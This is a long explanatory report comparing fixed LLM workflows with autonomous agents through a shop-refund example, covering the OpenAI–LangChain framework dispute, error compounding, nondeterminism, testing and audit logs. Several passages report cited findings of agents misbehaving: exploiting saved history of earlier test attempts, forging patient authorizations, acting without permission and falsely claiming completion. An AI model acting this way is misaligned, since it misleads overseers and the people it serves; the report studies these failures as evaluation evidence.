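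### The dispute over frameworks

In the guide, OpenAI started a public argument by criticising "declarative" frameworks, in which developers must define every branch, loop and condition in advance as a graph. It granted that these graphs are visually clear, but wrote that they become cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic and often require developers to learn a specialised language. It recommended its own toolkit, the Agents SDK, which lets developers write ordinary code without laying out the whole graph first.

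Chase, whose company LangChain makes the graph framework LangGraph, replied to the passage phrase by phrase on 20 April 2025, saying it had initially angered him. His main objection was that OpenAI had confused notation (whether a developer writes a graph or ordinary code) with design (whether the code or the model chooses the next step). An open-ended agent written as a graph is just as flexible as the same agent written in the Agents SDK.

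Chase is right about this, since the refund agent's graph has only a few parts. A workflow with many branches becomes cumbersome whether it is written as a graph or in ordinary code. OpenAI's complaint is a fair argument for using an agent in such cases, but a weak argument against graphs.

Chase also denied that the Agents SDK is ordinary code. It provides a ready-made agent that takes a model, a prompt and some tools, and it hides the loop. He thinks the hardest part of building a reliable agent is giving the model the right context at each step, and that a ready-made agent makes it harder to see what the model receives. His company, LangChain, had learned this from its own early product, which had the same fault. Developers in a LangChain survey named performance quality as the biggest obstacle to using more agents. Chase attributes most failures to missing or badly prepared context rather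 than weak models, but he bases this on his company's experience, not on the survey.

He has an obvious interest in the outcome, since the post promotes LangGraph and LangSmith, LangChain's product for inspecting what agents do. Some of his claims are sales talk. For example, he says the Agents SDK can do only 10% of what LangGraph can, but gives no measurement. He does accept that teams may not need a framework if they don't need its features or would rather build them themselves. He also quotes Anthropic's warning about hidden code to argue against ready-made agents, but Anthropic was warning about frameworks in general, so it applies to LangGraph too.

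Latent Space's newsletter post *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph* says that developers received OpenAI's guide less warmly than Anthropic's. It describes Chase's argument as remarkably balanced for someone with "obvious skin in the game", and traces the dispute to a disagreement about whether better models will soon make hand-built workflows unnecessary. The companies gave similar advice on what developers should do in the meantime. Chase quoted both guides in support of using a workflow wherever one is sufficient, though he went further than either when he wrote that workflows are in many cases more reliable and perform better.

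### The editor's note and the viral videos

Anthropic has revised its article since 2024. By March 2026, its example of routing easy questions to a cheap model used Claude Haiku 4.5, which didn't exist when the article first appeared. Anthropic seems to have added an editor's note later. In *Anthropic Agents vs Workflows*, a blog post from 30 November, Ganglani (2026) reports that the note now opens the page. According to him, it says that much of the "tooling landscape" has changed since December 2024 and refers readers to an account of how Anthropic built Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. He dates the page's last change to 9 October 2026.

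The page had no such note in March, which fits Ganglani's account. But his wording of the note may not be exact, since elsewhere in the post he presents a slightly altered version of Anthropic's definition of an agent as its "exact wording". If he reports the note accurately, it concerns tools and products and doesn't withdraw the distinction between workflows and agents or the advice to start simple.

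Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these can become wrong as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early near its context limit, so Anthropic made the harness reset the context. A developer may find similar workarounds in an old workflow, such as a gate that catches a mistake newer models no longer make. The shop's 100-dollar limit is different because it reflects how much money the shop is willing to risk without human review.

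In late November 2026, YouTube creators posted a wave of videos claiming that Anthropic had turned against agents. Ganglani found such videos on at least five channels, with titles such as "Anthropic Warns: STOP Building AI Agents", and several of the creators cited the editor's note as proof. In a follow-up on 3 December, *Anthropic Moving Away From AI Agents?* (2026), he counted at least 14 videos in seven languages, with more than a million views in total.

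He traces the story to a different talk in each of his two posts. The first is on Anthropic's channel, and its description mentioned that the company had rebuilt the infrastructure for Managed Agents three times before selling it. The second is a conference talk by Zhang, who co-wrote the 2024 article, and his colleague Mahesh Murag. Its title, *Don't Build Agents, Build Skills Instead*, makes the misreading easier to understand.

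A skill here is a package of instructions, scripts and other files that a model loads when a task needs it. Ganglani explains that Zhang and Murag objected to building a general-purpose agent for every problem and wanted developers to write narrower skills instead. The refund desk's returns procedure could be one skill and its warranty procedure another. The model would still decide which skill to load and what to do next, so the system would still be an agent by the definition in Anthropic's 2024 article.

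## How much more predictable is a fixed workflow?

A system is predictable if someone can say before a run which steps it will take and what it will cost. By this standard, the refund workflow is very predictable. It has four paths, each with two model calls, one order lookup, and at most one payment or handover to staff.

The refund agent has five tools and may make up to ten tool calls. Any of the five tools could come next each time, so there are 5ᵏ possible sequences of k calls. For runs of one to ten calls, the total is

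5 + 5² + 5³ + … + 5¹⁰ = 12,207,030

This counts only tool names, so refunding this week's kettle and refunding last year's toaster both count as `pay_refund`. The number of runs that differ in ways the shop cares about is even larger.

### Why most of these sequences never occur

An agent uses only a tiny share of the possible sequences of tool calls. Many would be pointless, such as tracking the same parcel ten times. Others would call a tool before the agent had the information the tool needs. For example, an agent has to read a file before it can edit it (Lee, 2026, *Capable but Unreliable*). Lee analysed runs by 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of realistic jobs in software such as calendars, email and online shops. On 58% of the tasks with enough successful runs to compare, different models succeeded with much the same set of tools.

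*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured the variation by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The agents had ten tools and up to ten passes through the loop, which allows more than 11 billion sequences of tool calls even with one call per pass. But ten runs of a task produced on average only 1.6 different sequences with the steadiest models, and 3.3 with the least steady, Llama 3.3 70B. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", caused more variation than clear ones.

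Tool inputs varied more between runs than the order of tool calls did. On a scale where 1 means every run matched, the order scored 0.87 and the inputs 0.69. The variation in inputs didn't predict failure in Yagubyan's tasks, where the differences were mostly in the wording of searches and messages. It would matter more at the refund desk if one run refunded the kettle and the next refunded the toaster.

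Ten runs can't reveal much about rare behaviour, though. A sequence that occurs in 1% of runs has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten, but a shop with 10,000 refund requests a year would see it about 100 times. The figure of 12 million is a poor guide to what an agent usually does, but it reflects how little the agent's code rules out, whereas the workflow's code contains even the rarest path.

### A ceiling on cost and time

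A developer who knows every path can also put a ceiling on cost and time. In *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, Yang and Zhu (2026) calculate the expected running time of a sequential workflow by adding the expected times of its steps. The developer of the refund workflow can add up the cost of the steps in each of its four paths in the same way. The cost of the most expensive path is the ceiling, as long as messages and replies have a maximum length.

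A limit on tool calls gives the agent a ceiling too, but typical runs may fall far below it. The harness sends the whole context again with each model call. Suppose the first call contains 2,000 tokens and each later call adds another 500. The run for the late kettle, with three model calls, would send 7,500 tokens. A run that used all ten tool calls would make 11 model calls and send 49,500 tokens. The shop can't know beforehand which kind of run a customer's message will lead to.

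A fixed workflow has a ceiling only if its loops do, and Anthropic's sample evaluator loop has none.

### Compounding errors and recovery

Errors are also more likely to accumulate in longer runs. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and errors are independent and never corrected, a ten-step run succeeds 82% of the time and a fifty-step run 36%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out how long a task a system can handle. If p is the chance of getting one step right and s is the success rate the developer wants, the longest feasible task has

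H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With p at 98%, a system has an even chance of completing 34 steps. With p at 99%, it has an even chance of completing 69. One percentage point, which would hardly show in a test of single steps, doubles the length of the task.

Both calculations assume that nobody and nothing ever corrects an error. Suppose instead that the system catches 90% of errors and retries the failed step once, again with a 98% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

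0.98 + 0.02 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.99764

and fifty steps succeed about 89% of the time. The result depends heavily on the share of errors the system catches:

| Errors caught and retried once | Ten steps succeed | Fifty steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% |
| 20% | 85% | 44% |
| 60% | 92% | 66% |
| 90% | 98% | 89% |

An agent that notices most of its mistakes can get through fifty steps more reliably than a chain with no checks gets through ten. This is the main weakness of the argument that agents must fail at long tasks because errors compound. A workflow can also recover, but only where a developer has written a gate or a retry, whereas an agent can go back at any point, for instance when a parcel's tracking page contradicts the order record. However, each correction adds steps, so recovery makes an agent more reliable but its cost harder to predict.

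Whether agents catch 90% of errors depends on the type of error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers deliberately broke the tools of agents built on six models. The agents treated the failure as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The agents also reported problems in 27% of trials in which nothing was wrong. A small model may do far worse. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, recovered from only 19% of its own faulty steps on two tests of tool use.

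Noticing an error is also not enough to repair it. The agents in *UndoBench* (2026) completed 84% of tasks under normal conditions. When the researchers injected faults, the agents recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying was particularly risky, because in 53% of trials it repeated an action that had already taken effect. At the refund desk, a retry could refund the customer twice if the first payment went through but its confirmation was lost. A retry written into a workflow could cause the same error.

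### Errors that lead to more errors

The arithmetic above also holds only if errors are independent, and they often aren't. Lee found that after an agent called a tool outside the usual set for a task, the chance that its next call would also be outside the set rose by 22.7 percentage points, probably because the result of a bad call stays in the context and influences the next choice.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. In its example, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of becoming clean again at each step, about 60% survive. The numbers are invented for illustration,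 but like the table, they show that recovery matters more than the number of steps.

Wang and colleagues also had Anthropic's Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that better use of evidence could prevent many failures. The sample had no successful runs, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents recover from errors.

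*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". According to the survey, long runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly. In a simulated vending-machine business, for example, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes got stuck in a loop and rarely got out. A smooth curve such as 0.98ⁿ would not predict this pattern.

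Fixed steps can make recovery from errors easier or harder. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed its million steps by splitting the task into tiny pieces and correcting errors at every one. The method works if the model is likely to get each piece right and no wrong answer is more likely. *LEAD* (2026) examines what happens when this condition fails. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer to one hard step, voting among several attempts doesn't help, and later steps that run in isolation can't undo the error. The chain that turned "$43" into "43.0" had the same weakness.

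### Why a fixed workflow is still not deterministic

The code in the refund workflow always handles a given label the same way, but the model may not always produce the same label. A model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. At a temperature above zero, the software picks partly at random, favoring high scores. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

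In practice it may not, because computers round numbers as they add them. Rounding to three significant digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order of addition changes the result slightly, and if two tokens have almost the same score, that difference can change which one ranks first.

The order varies because a provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that the same request can get different results depending on its batch, even though the calculation for each batch is repeatable. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that these differences can be large enough to undermine benchmark scores.

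Providers could prevent this variation. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that outputs no longer depended on the batch, and got 1,000 identical outputs from a small model. But the first version of this method cut the number of requests the system could handle by about 60%.

In the refund workflow, a changed token matters most in the one-word label. A clear refund request will almost certainly get the same label every time. The message about the late kettle could get "refund" on one run and "order_question" on the next, but the customer would still go down one of the same four paths. In an agent, a different first step changes the context for every later step, so two runs can become more different with each step.

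Agents vary from run to run even on simple tasks. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents with three tools the same 200 questions ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Each question led to an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. On the harder tasks that Lee analysed, in 22.5% of model-task pairs the model succeeded in some of its three attempts and failed in others.

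A stable overall pass rate can hide variation in individual tasks. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) tested a system in which models plan and write data-processing code under fixed rules for checking and retrying. Although the models ran at temperature zero, only 78% of tasks were deterministic from run to run, while the overall pass rate stayed within four percentage points.

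### One procedure, delivered whole or step by step

In *One Step at a Time* (October 2026), Schabert and Peters tested how much predictability a fixed order adds. They ran 15,475 trials on SOP-Bench, a benchmark built on standard operating procedures, the written instructions that organisations use for routine tasks. The trials covered 13 areas of business, such as classifying dangerous goods and registering patients. Schabert works for Amazon Web Services, which sells Bedrock, the service that ran the models.

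In one version, the model received the whole procedure in its prompt and chose its own steps, much as OpenAI recommends turning procedures into numbered instructions. In the other, a server gave the model the same procedure one step at a time, releasing the next step only after the model reported finishing the current one. The second version is only partly fixed, because the model still decides which tools to call within a step.

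Schabert and Peters measured predictability in two ways. Adherence is the share of trials in which the model called at least half of the tools the procedure required. Path consistency is the share of those trials that followed the most common sequence of tool calls. They also measured accuracy twice, first counting all correct answers and then only those from trials that met the adherence test. The table shows the results when the server delivered the procedure step by step instead of whole:

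| Model | Adherence | Path consistency | All correct answers | Correct answers with adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (small) | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | +2.3 points | +6.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | −2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | −4.7 points | −2.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | −3.8 points | −1.7 points |

Adherence rose for every model. Path consistency also rose, but the gains for Ministral and Kimi were small enough to be chance. For simple lists of steps, the effect could be large. GLM used six different sequences to classify dangerous goods when it had the whole procedure, and only one when it got the steps separately. Ministral, however, followed the procedure more often but in more different ways. On video classification, its number of sequences rose from 44 to 85.

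In the trials on checking business customers, each model that had the whole procedure at once reached 31% to 49% of its correct answers without following it. For Kimi, the strongest model, it was 34 out of 71. An ordinary accuracy score would count these answers as successes, but a bank that must carry out the checks by law couldn't accept them. When the models received the procedure one step at a time, the share fell to between 0% and 8%. The paper's introduction says the models reached these answers without calling a single required tool, but its measure shows only that they called fewer than half of the required tools.

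The three stronger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of accuracy when they received the steps one at a time. They could no longer look ahead, which hurt most in procedures with many branches. Accuracy on video classification fell by an average of 21.6 points, counting only correct answers that followed the procedure. The small model gained 6.5 points by that measure, but about two-thirds of the gain came from answers that were already correct but had not followed the procedure. Its overall accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

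The gain in adherence from step-by-step delivery holds when Schabert and Peters set the threshold anywhere from 30% to 70% of the required tools. When they required every tool, adherence fell for two models, from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They argue that this strict test is unfair because the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task needs, and they had to estimate some of the lists from the runs with the whole procedure. Their argument is reasonable, but it also means that nobody knows how often the stronger models carried out the full procedure in either version.

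There are other reasons for caution about the study. Each model did each task only once per version, so path consistency compares different tasks in the same area and doesn't measure whether the same task would run the same way twice. Schabert and Peters also used records from the step-by-step version to correct faults in the procedures, working with some of the same tasks they later tested. This may have favoured that version. The more predictable version also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per trial, because it sent the growing conversation again at each step.

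### A script and an agent at a breast clinic

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, November 2026) compared an agent with an even more rigid design, an ordinary script with no language model. Both were meant to download mammogram and breast ultrasound reports for a doctor's patients from a Brazilian laboratory's website. The script clicked through the site in a fixed order. The agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, chose where to click but used ordinary code to filter the exams and save the reports.

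Both programs processed the same 69 patients in two rounds a week apart. The script made the right decision about an exam 98.9% of the time and the agent 96.5%. The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents.

The difference between the rounds says more about predictability. The script found all 71 of the required exams both times. The agent missed five in the first round, for a score of 93%, and none in the second. So the agent did better the second time, but the doctor couldn't have known beforehand which kind of round she would get. Overall accuracy changed by 3.5 percentage points for the agent and 0.4 for the script. (The paper also reports that both programs completed every patient's downloads, which is hard to square with the five missing exams.)

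The script also made mistakes. It downloaded five documents that it shouldn't have, two in one round and three in the other. Schulz and colleagues traced the errors to a rule that sometimes selected the wrong part of the web page, or a part that was still loading. Even a program without a model can vary when it depends on a website. After they corrected the rule, the error didn't appear again.

The comparison covered only two rounds, one website and one inexpensive model. More importantly, the website's layout didn't change during the study. Such scripts tend to break when someone moves a button, and the usual argument for an agent is that it can find the button again. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this. Their results support using a script for a stable website, but a clinic whose laboratory redesigns its site every few months might reach a different conclusion.

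### Predictable but wrong

Predictability is how well we can tell in advance what a system will do, while reliability is how often it gets the right result. The two often go together. The agents in Mehta's study were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two different sequences in ten runs. They were right only 41% to 65% of the time on questions where they used four or more, partly because those questions were harder.

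But on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the agent worked in nearly the same way every time and usually got the answer wrong. These questions accounted for 61% of the errors made by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model in the study. (Some of the answers marked wrong were correct, but the automatic scoring failed to recognise them.) Running an agent several times and taking the most common answer does little to correct such errors, and it raised accuracy by at most two points in Mehta's tests.

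A fixed workflow can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop's policy allows 30 days from delivery, but the developer's code counts from the date of the order. A customer whose parcel took two weeks to arrive has only 16 days to get an automatic refund. Because each request still goes down one of the four paths and costs what the developer expected, the shop could go months without noticing the error.

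Schabert and Peters found a fault of this kind in their pilot runs. A customer service procedure listed the conditions for escalating a case before the conditions for resolving it, and models that received the steps one by one escalated cases they should have resolved. The step-by-step version scored 14 points below the version that gave models the whole procedure. The records showed that the errors came from the same two steps. An automated tool put the conditions in the right order in under a minute, which reduced the gap to four points.

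## How does the choice change what can be tested and audited?

The developer could have caught the shop's 30-day mistake with one test. They would enter an order placed 34 days ago and delivered 20 days ago, and check that the workflow refunds it. An agent that reads the policy from its context has no line of code to test this way, so the developer has to run it many times and see what it does.

### Testing the refund workflow

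A unit test runs one piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. To test the workflow's branches, the developer replaces the sorting call with a fixed label, so no model runs at all:

| Label | Age of order | Price | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 30 days | $100 | Code pays the refund |
| refund | 31 days | $100 | Request goes to staff |
| refund | 30 days | $100.01 | Request goes to staff |
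| order_question | Any | Any | Customer gets the order status |
| An invalid label | Any | Any | Message goes to staff |

These five tests cover all four paths and both limits. They take a fraction of a second and give the same result every time.

Each of the two model calls needs its own test set. For the sorting call, someone labels a few hundred old messages, and a script counts how often the model picks the same label. For the drafting call, a script can compare the amounts and dates in each draft with the order record, while a person or another model judges the tone.

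When a fixed workflow gets a case wrong, the developer can check each step's output to find where the error began. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* does this for 158 products that its system put under the wrong four-digit heading. In 102 cases, the right heading survived the main ranking stage, but the model ranked another heading first. In 35, the search stage never found the right heading. Better ranking would therefore help more than better search, which the final answers alone could not have shown.

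The labels can be wrong too. At the finer six-digit level, the system disagreed with the benchmark's label on 226 products. After a review by another model and a customs expert, the team judged that, under the tariff rules, its system was correct in 96 cases and the label in 34. Most of the rest were borderline. The team was judging its own system and calls the audit preliminary, but a shop's own labels probably contain some errors as well.

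### Testing the refund agent

Unit tests still work for the agent's tools and its loop. A developer can check that the harness hands over to a person after ten tool calls or, if the refund limit is in `pay_refund`, that the tool rejects a payment of 400 dollars. But unit tests can't cover the model's choices, because nobody can list 12 million sequences of tool calls. Developers instead run the agent on sample requests in a sandbox.

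Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, distinguishes the outcome of such a run from its transcript, another word for trajectory. The agent may write that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund. Anthropic's example of a test for a refund request therefore combines several checks:

- The database must show a processed refund and a resolved ticket.
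- The agent must have verified the customer's identity, paid at most 100 dollars and sent a confirmation.
- The conversation must take no more than ten turns.
- A model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the result clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up.

In tests of customer-service agents, a second model often plays the customer. Each run should start from a clean copy of the sandbox, because an agent may exploit what earlier runs left behind. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved code history of previous attempts.

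Failures are harder to reproduce in an agent, since a second run may take another route or get different data from the tools. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this with software that records every model answer and tool result, then replays some of them while running new code for the rest. In one of six test incidents, the agent used the order number to set the refund amount. The replayed test fails with the original payment tool and passes once the tool has a payment cap. The researchers simulated the models, and each recording covers one input, so the test can show that the cap blocks this payment but not that a model will stop requesting it.

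### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the agent handles n sandbox requests without a wrong payment. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails on 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no failures falls below 5% at 299 runs. After 299 clean runs, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Getting below 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean runs, a figure that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives for tests of harmful output. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence level.

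| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | About 1,390 |
| 50 | 5.8% | About 580 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough to notice large effects early in development, but far too few to show that wrong payments are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs make a wrong payment, the developer needs 299 runs if none of them do, or 473 if one does.

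The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the requests that real customers send. A tester who runs the message about the late kettle 299 times learns very little about how the system handles requests about toasters.

The same arithmetic applies to the workflow's model calls, but each trial is one short call, and a script can check the sorting call's answer. To have 95% confidence in both calls at once, the developer needs a stricter test for each. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the 5% allowance for error among the checks, which here means 368 clean results per call.

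Each trial of an agent is a complete run, which can be expensive. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents that arrange medical care for simulated patients, at an average cost of $0.20 to $5.46 per run depending on the model. At $5.46 each, 2,995 runs would cost about $16,000. The shop would pay less because a refund request is a much shorter job.

### One success or eight in a row

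Developers use two similar-looking measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with a 90% success rate per run and independent runs,

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1⁸ ≈ 99.999999%

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

Pass@k suits a coding agent whose attempts go through automated tests, because the developer can throw away the failures. It is unsuitable for an agent that handles refunds, because each attempt may move money. Pass^8 for that agent is the chance that eight customers with the same request all get the right result.

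Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. To estimate it, they run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%. They then average over all tasks.

GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, but its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task (pass^8) was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance, pass^8 would be only 2%. It is higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. For a shop's agent, an average success rate of 90% could mean that every customer has a one-in-ten chance of a wrong result, or that one kind of request always fails. The second problem is much easier to find and fix, and the shop can tell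 which one it has by running each request several times.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Overall reliability, which also includes stability under small changes and how well an agent predicts its own success, improved far less over the period than accuracy. It rose moderately on customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA, a set of more open-ended research tasks. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, and results might differ with another.

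### What a correct outcome can hide

τ-bench checks whether the database ends up in the right state and whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could pass after issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of successful τ-bench runs by three newer models. These percentages depend heavily on the judge and the rules. GPT-5 did most of the judging, and it counted a violation when the agent took a forbidden action, made a false statement about policy or ignored a customer's preferences. Some violations are trivial. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), an automated checker found violations in runs with perfect scores, but 449 of 723 instances were messages in which the agent wrote to the user and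 called a tool at the same time.

BABA-Bench provides firmer evidence because ordinary software checks each action against the rules, although a model translates the agents' requests into a form the software can check. In 1,974 runs by 14 models, agents reached every required outcome 921 times, and they broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921 runs (28%). The most common problem was acting without permission. In one case, involving a patient who wants a mobility scooter, 16 runs achieved everything required, and in all 16 the agent put a false patient authorization on a consent form.

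Repeating such a test doesn't make the error go away, since a model that lacked a permission in one run of a case usually lacked one in at least one of the other two. The agents' own reports were also unreliable, as 32% of the final summaries that clearly claimed completion came from unfinished runs. Vasudevan and colleagues had no human baseline, so it is unclear how often human advocates break the same rules.

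### Grading a run with several valid routes

The obvious remedy is to grade the trajectory too, but there may be several good ones. For the late kettle, the agent could look up the order and then track the parcel, or do it the other way round. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) points out that many tests supply only one correct trajectory per request, although others would also work. Researchers have tried several ways of grading:

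| Method | How it would work for the kettle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The agent must look up the order, track the parcel and reply | Fails an agent that tracks the parcel first |
| List of accepted routes | Either order passes | Someone must think of every good route |
| Required effects | The agent must obtain the delivery date, with any suitable tool | Someone must list the effects and suitable tools |
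| Model as judge | Another model reads the run and grades it | The judge makes mistakes and needs checking against people |

*TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) uses exact matching among other measures, and a model judge when it has no reference trajectory. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) grades the effects of an agent's actions, and 15.5% of its checks on tool use accept two or more interchangeable tools. *AuditKIT* (2026) can accept several routes, but warns that matching a run to the closest accepted route gives an optimistic score. It also notes that a record of tool calls doesn't show whether the agent used the results. For example, the refund agent could look up a six-month-old order and pay the refund anyway.

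Anthropic found that tests requiring a fixed order of tool calls were too brittle, and it prefers to grade what the agent produced. Its refund example still requires an identity check, but the check can come at different points in the run. A shop can write similar rules for any run, such as "no payment before an order lookup". *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) also points to tests that compare runs with each other. For example, a developer could reword a customer's message and check that the agent still pays the same amount.

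Graders can be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Opus 4.5 also failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result. Anthropic describes this solution as better than the expected one, though it may be worse for the airline.

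### Retesting after a model upgrade

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that test evidence expires when the model, the documents or the tools change. In the refund workflow, a new model doesn't affect the branches, so the five unit tests remain valid. The developer only has to rerun the test sets for the two model calls, and can upgrade one call at a time.

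A fixed workflow can still give different answers when its model changes. When the tariff team replaced its main model with a smaller one and left the workflow unchanged, the two versions agreed on only 77.4% of six-digit codes. With an agent, a new model may also choose different steps, so the developer has to retest whole runs.

A provider may change a model without telling its customers. *AgentAssay* (2026) illustrates this with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, and the company learns of the problem from complaints. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the exact model version, logging it with every decision, and replaying recorded cases at each update, which developers call regression testing. Anthropic suggests building the test set from tasks the agent already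 handles almost perfectly, so a lower score is a sign that something has broken.

One new failure doesn't show that a model has become worse, because the same model might pass a case once and fail it the next time. *CASPER* (2026) therefore compares groups of related cases, such as all messages about late parcels. A developer needs about 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95% to 90%, or fewer if both versions handle the same messages. Many companies probably don't test this much. The announcement for Anthropic's online event *Evals for AI Agents* (2026) says most teams with agents can't tell whether a new model improves their product, but it gives no figures.

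### What an auditor can learn from the logs

For an automatic refund, the workflow's log might contain the message, the label, the order's age and price, the version of the code and the payment. An auditor can run the same code on the same values and confirm that they lead to a payment. The log can't show why the model chose the label "refund", so the auditor has to read the message and judge whether the label fits. The tariff system makes this easier by quoting the official notes behind each decision. A customs officer can check whether a note supports the tariff code, even if the note wasn't what led the model to its answer.

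If a model performs a check, the log entry for that step proves only that the model was called and what it answered. The same is true of the step records in Schabert and Peters's experiment, where the server moved to the next step once the model reported that it had finished.

An agent's log can prove that the agent paid 400 dollars or never looked up the order, but proving that it followed the policy is harder. Cao and colleagues explain that ordinary logs list the tool calls and their inputs but don't record whether each action complied with the rules or each statement matched the data. Someone has to work that out for every run, and Rabanser and colleagues note that such audits are more complicated when the sequence of actions varies. An auditor can read the workflow's code once to find out whether it could ever pay without looking up the order. For the agent, the auditor has to search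 all its past runs, and a later run may still skip the lookup.

The agent's own explanations are weak evidence. In one BABA-Bench run, Claude Opus 5 told a wheelchair clinic that the patient had signed a consent form for an evaluation there. The form covered only his primary care office. An auditor who read only that message would conclude the agent had permission, but the earlier conversation with the patient shows that it didn't. Pan and colleagues want logs to connect each task with the system's configuration, the information it retrieved, the permissions it checked, any human intervention and the effects outside the system. Such a log would have been enough to catch the false claim.

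### When every step passes and the system fails

A workflow can pass all its tests and still fail customers. The person who labels the message about the late kettle has to choose one label, which covers only half of the message. If the model chooses the same label, the test passes, but the customer gets no answer to the other half. Similarly, a developer who misread the 30-day rule would probably repeat the mistake in the unit test.

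Steps can also fail in combination. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single part appears to have failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practitioners' reports on coding agents, found that improving one part of a system often doesn't improve the final result.

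Developers can't calculate a workflow's overall accuracy by multiplying the scores of its steps. If the sorting call is right 97% of the time and the drafting call 98%, multiplying gives 95.1% for the pair, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Depending on how much the errors overlap, both calls could be right anywhere from 95% to 97% of the time. The workflow can also fail when both calls are right, if it has no suitable path for the request.

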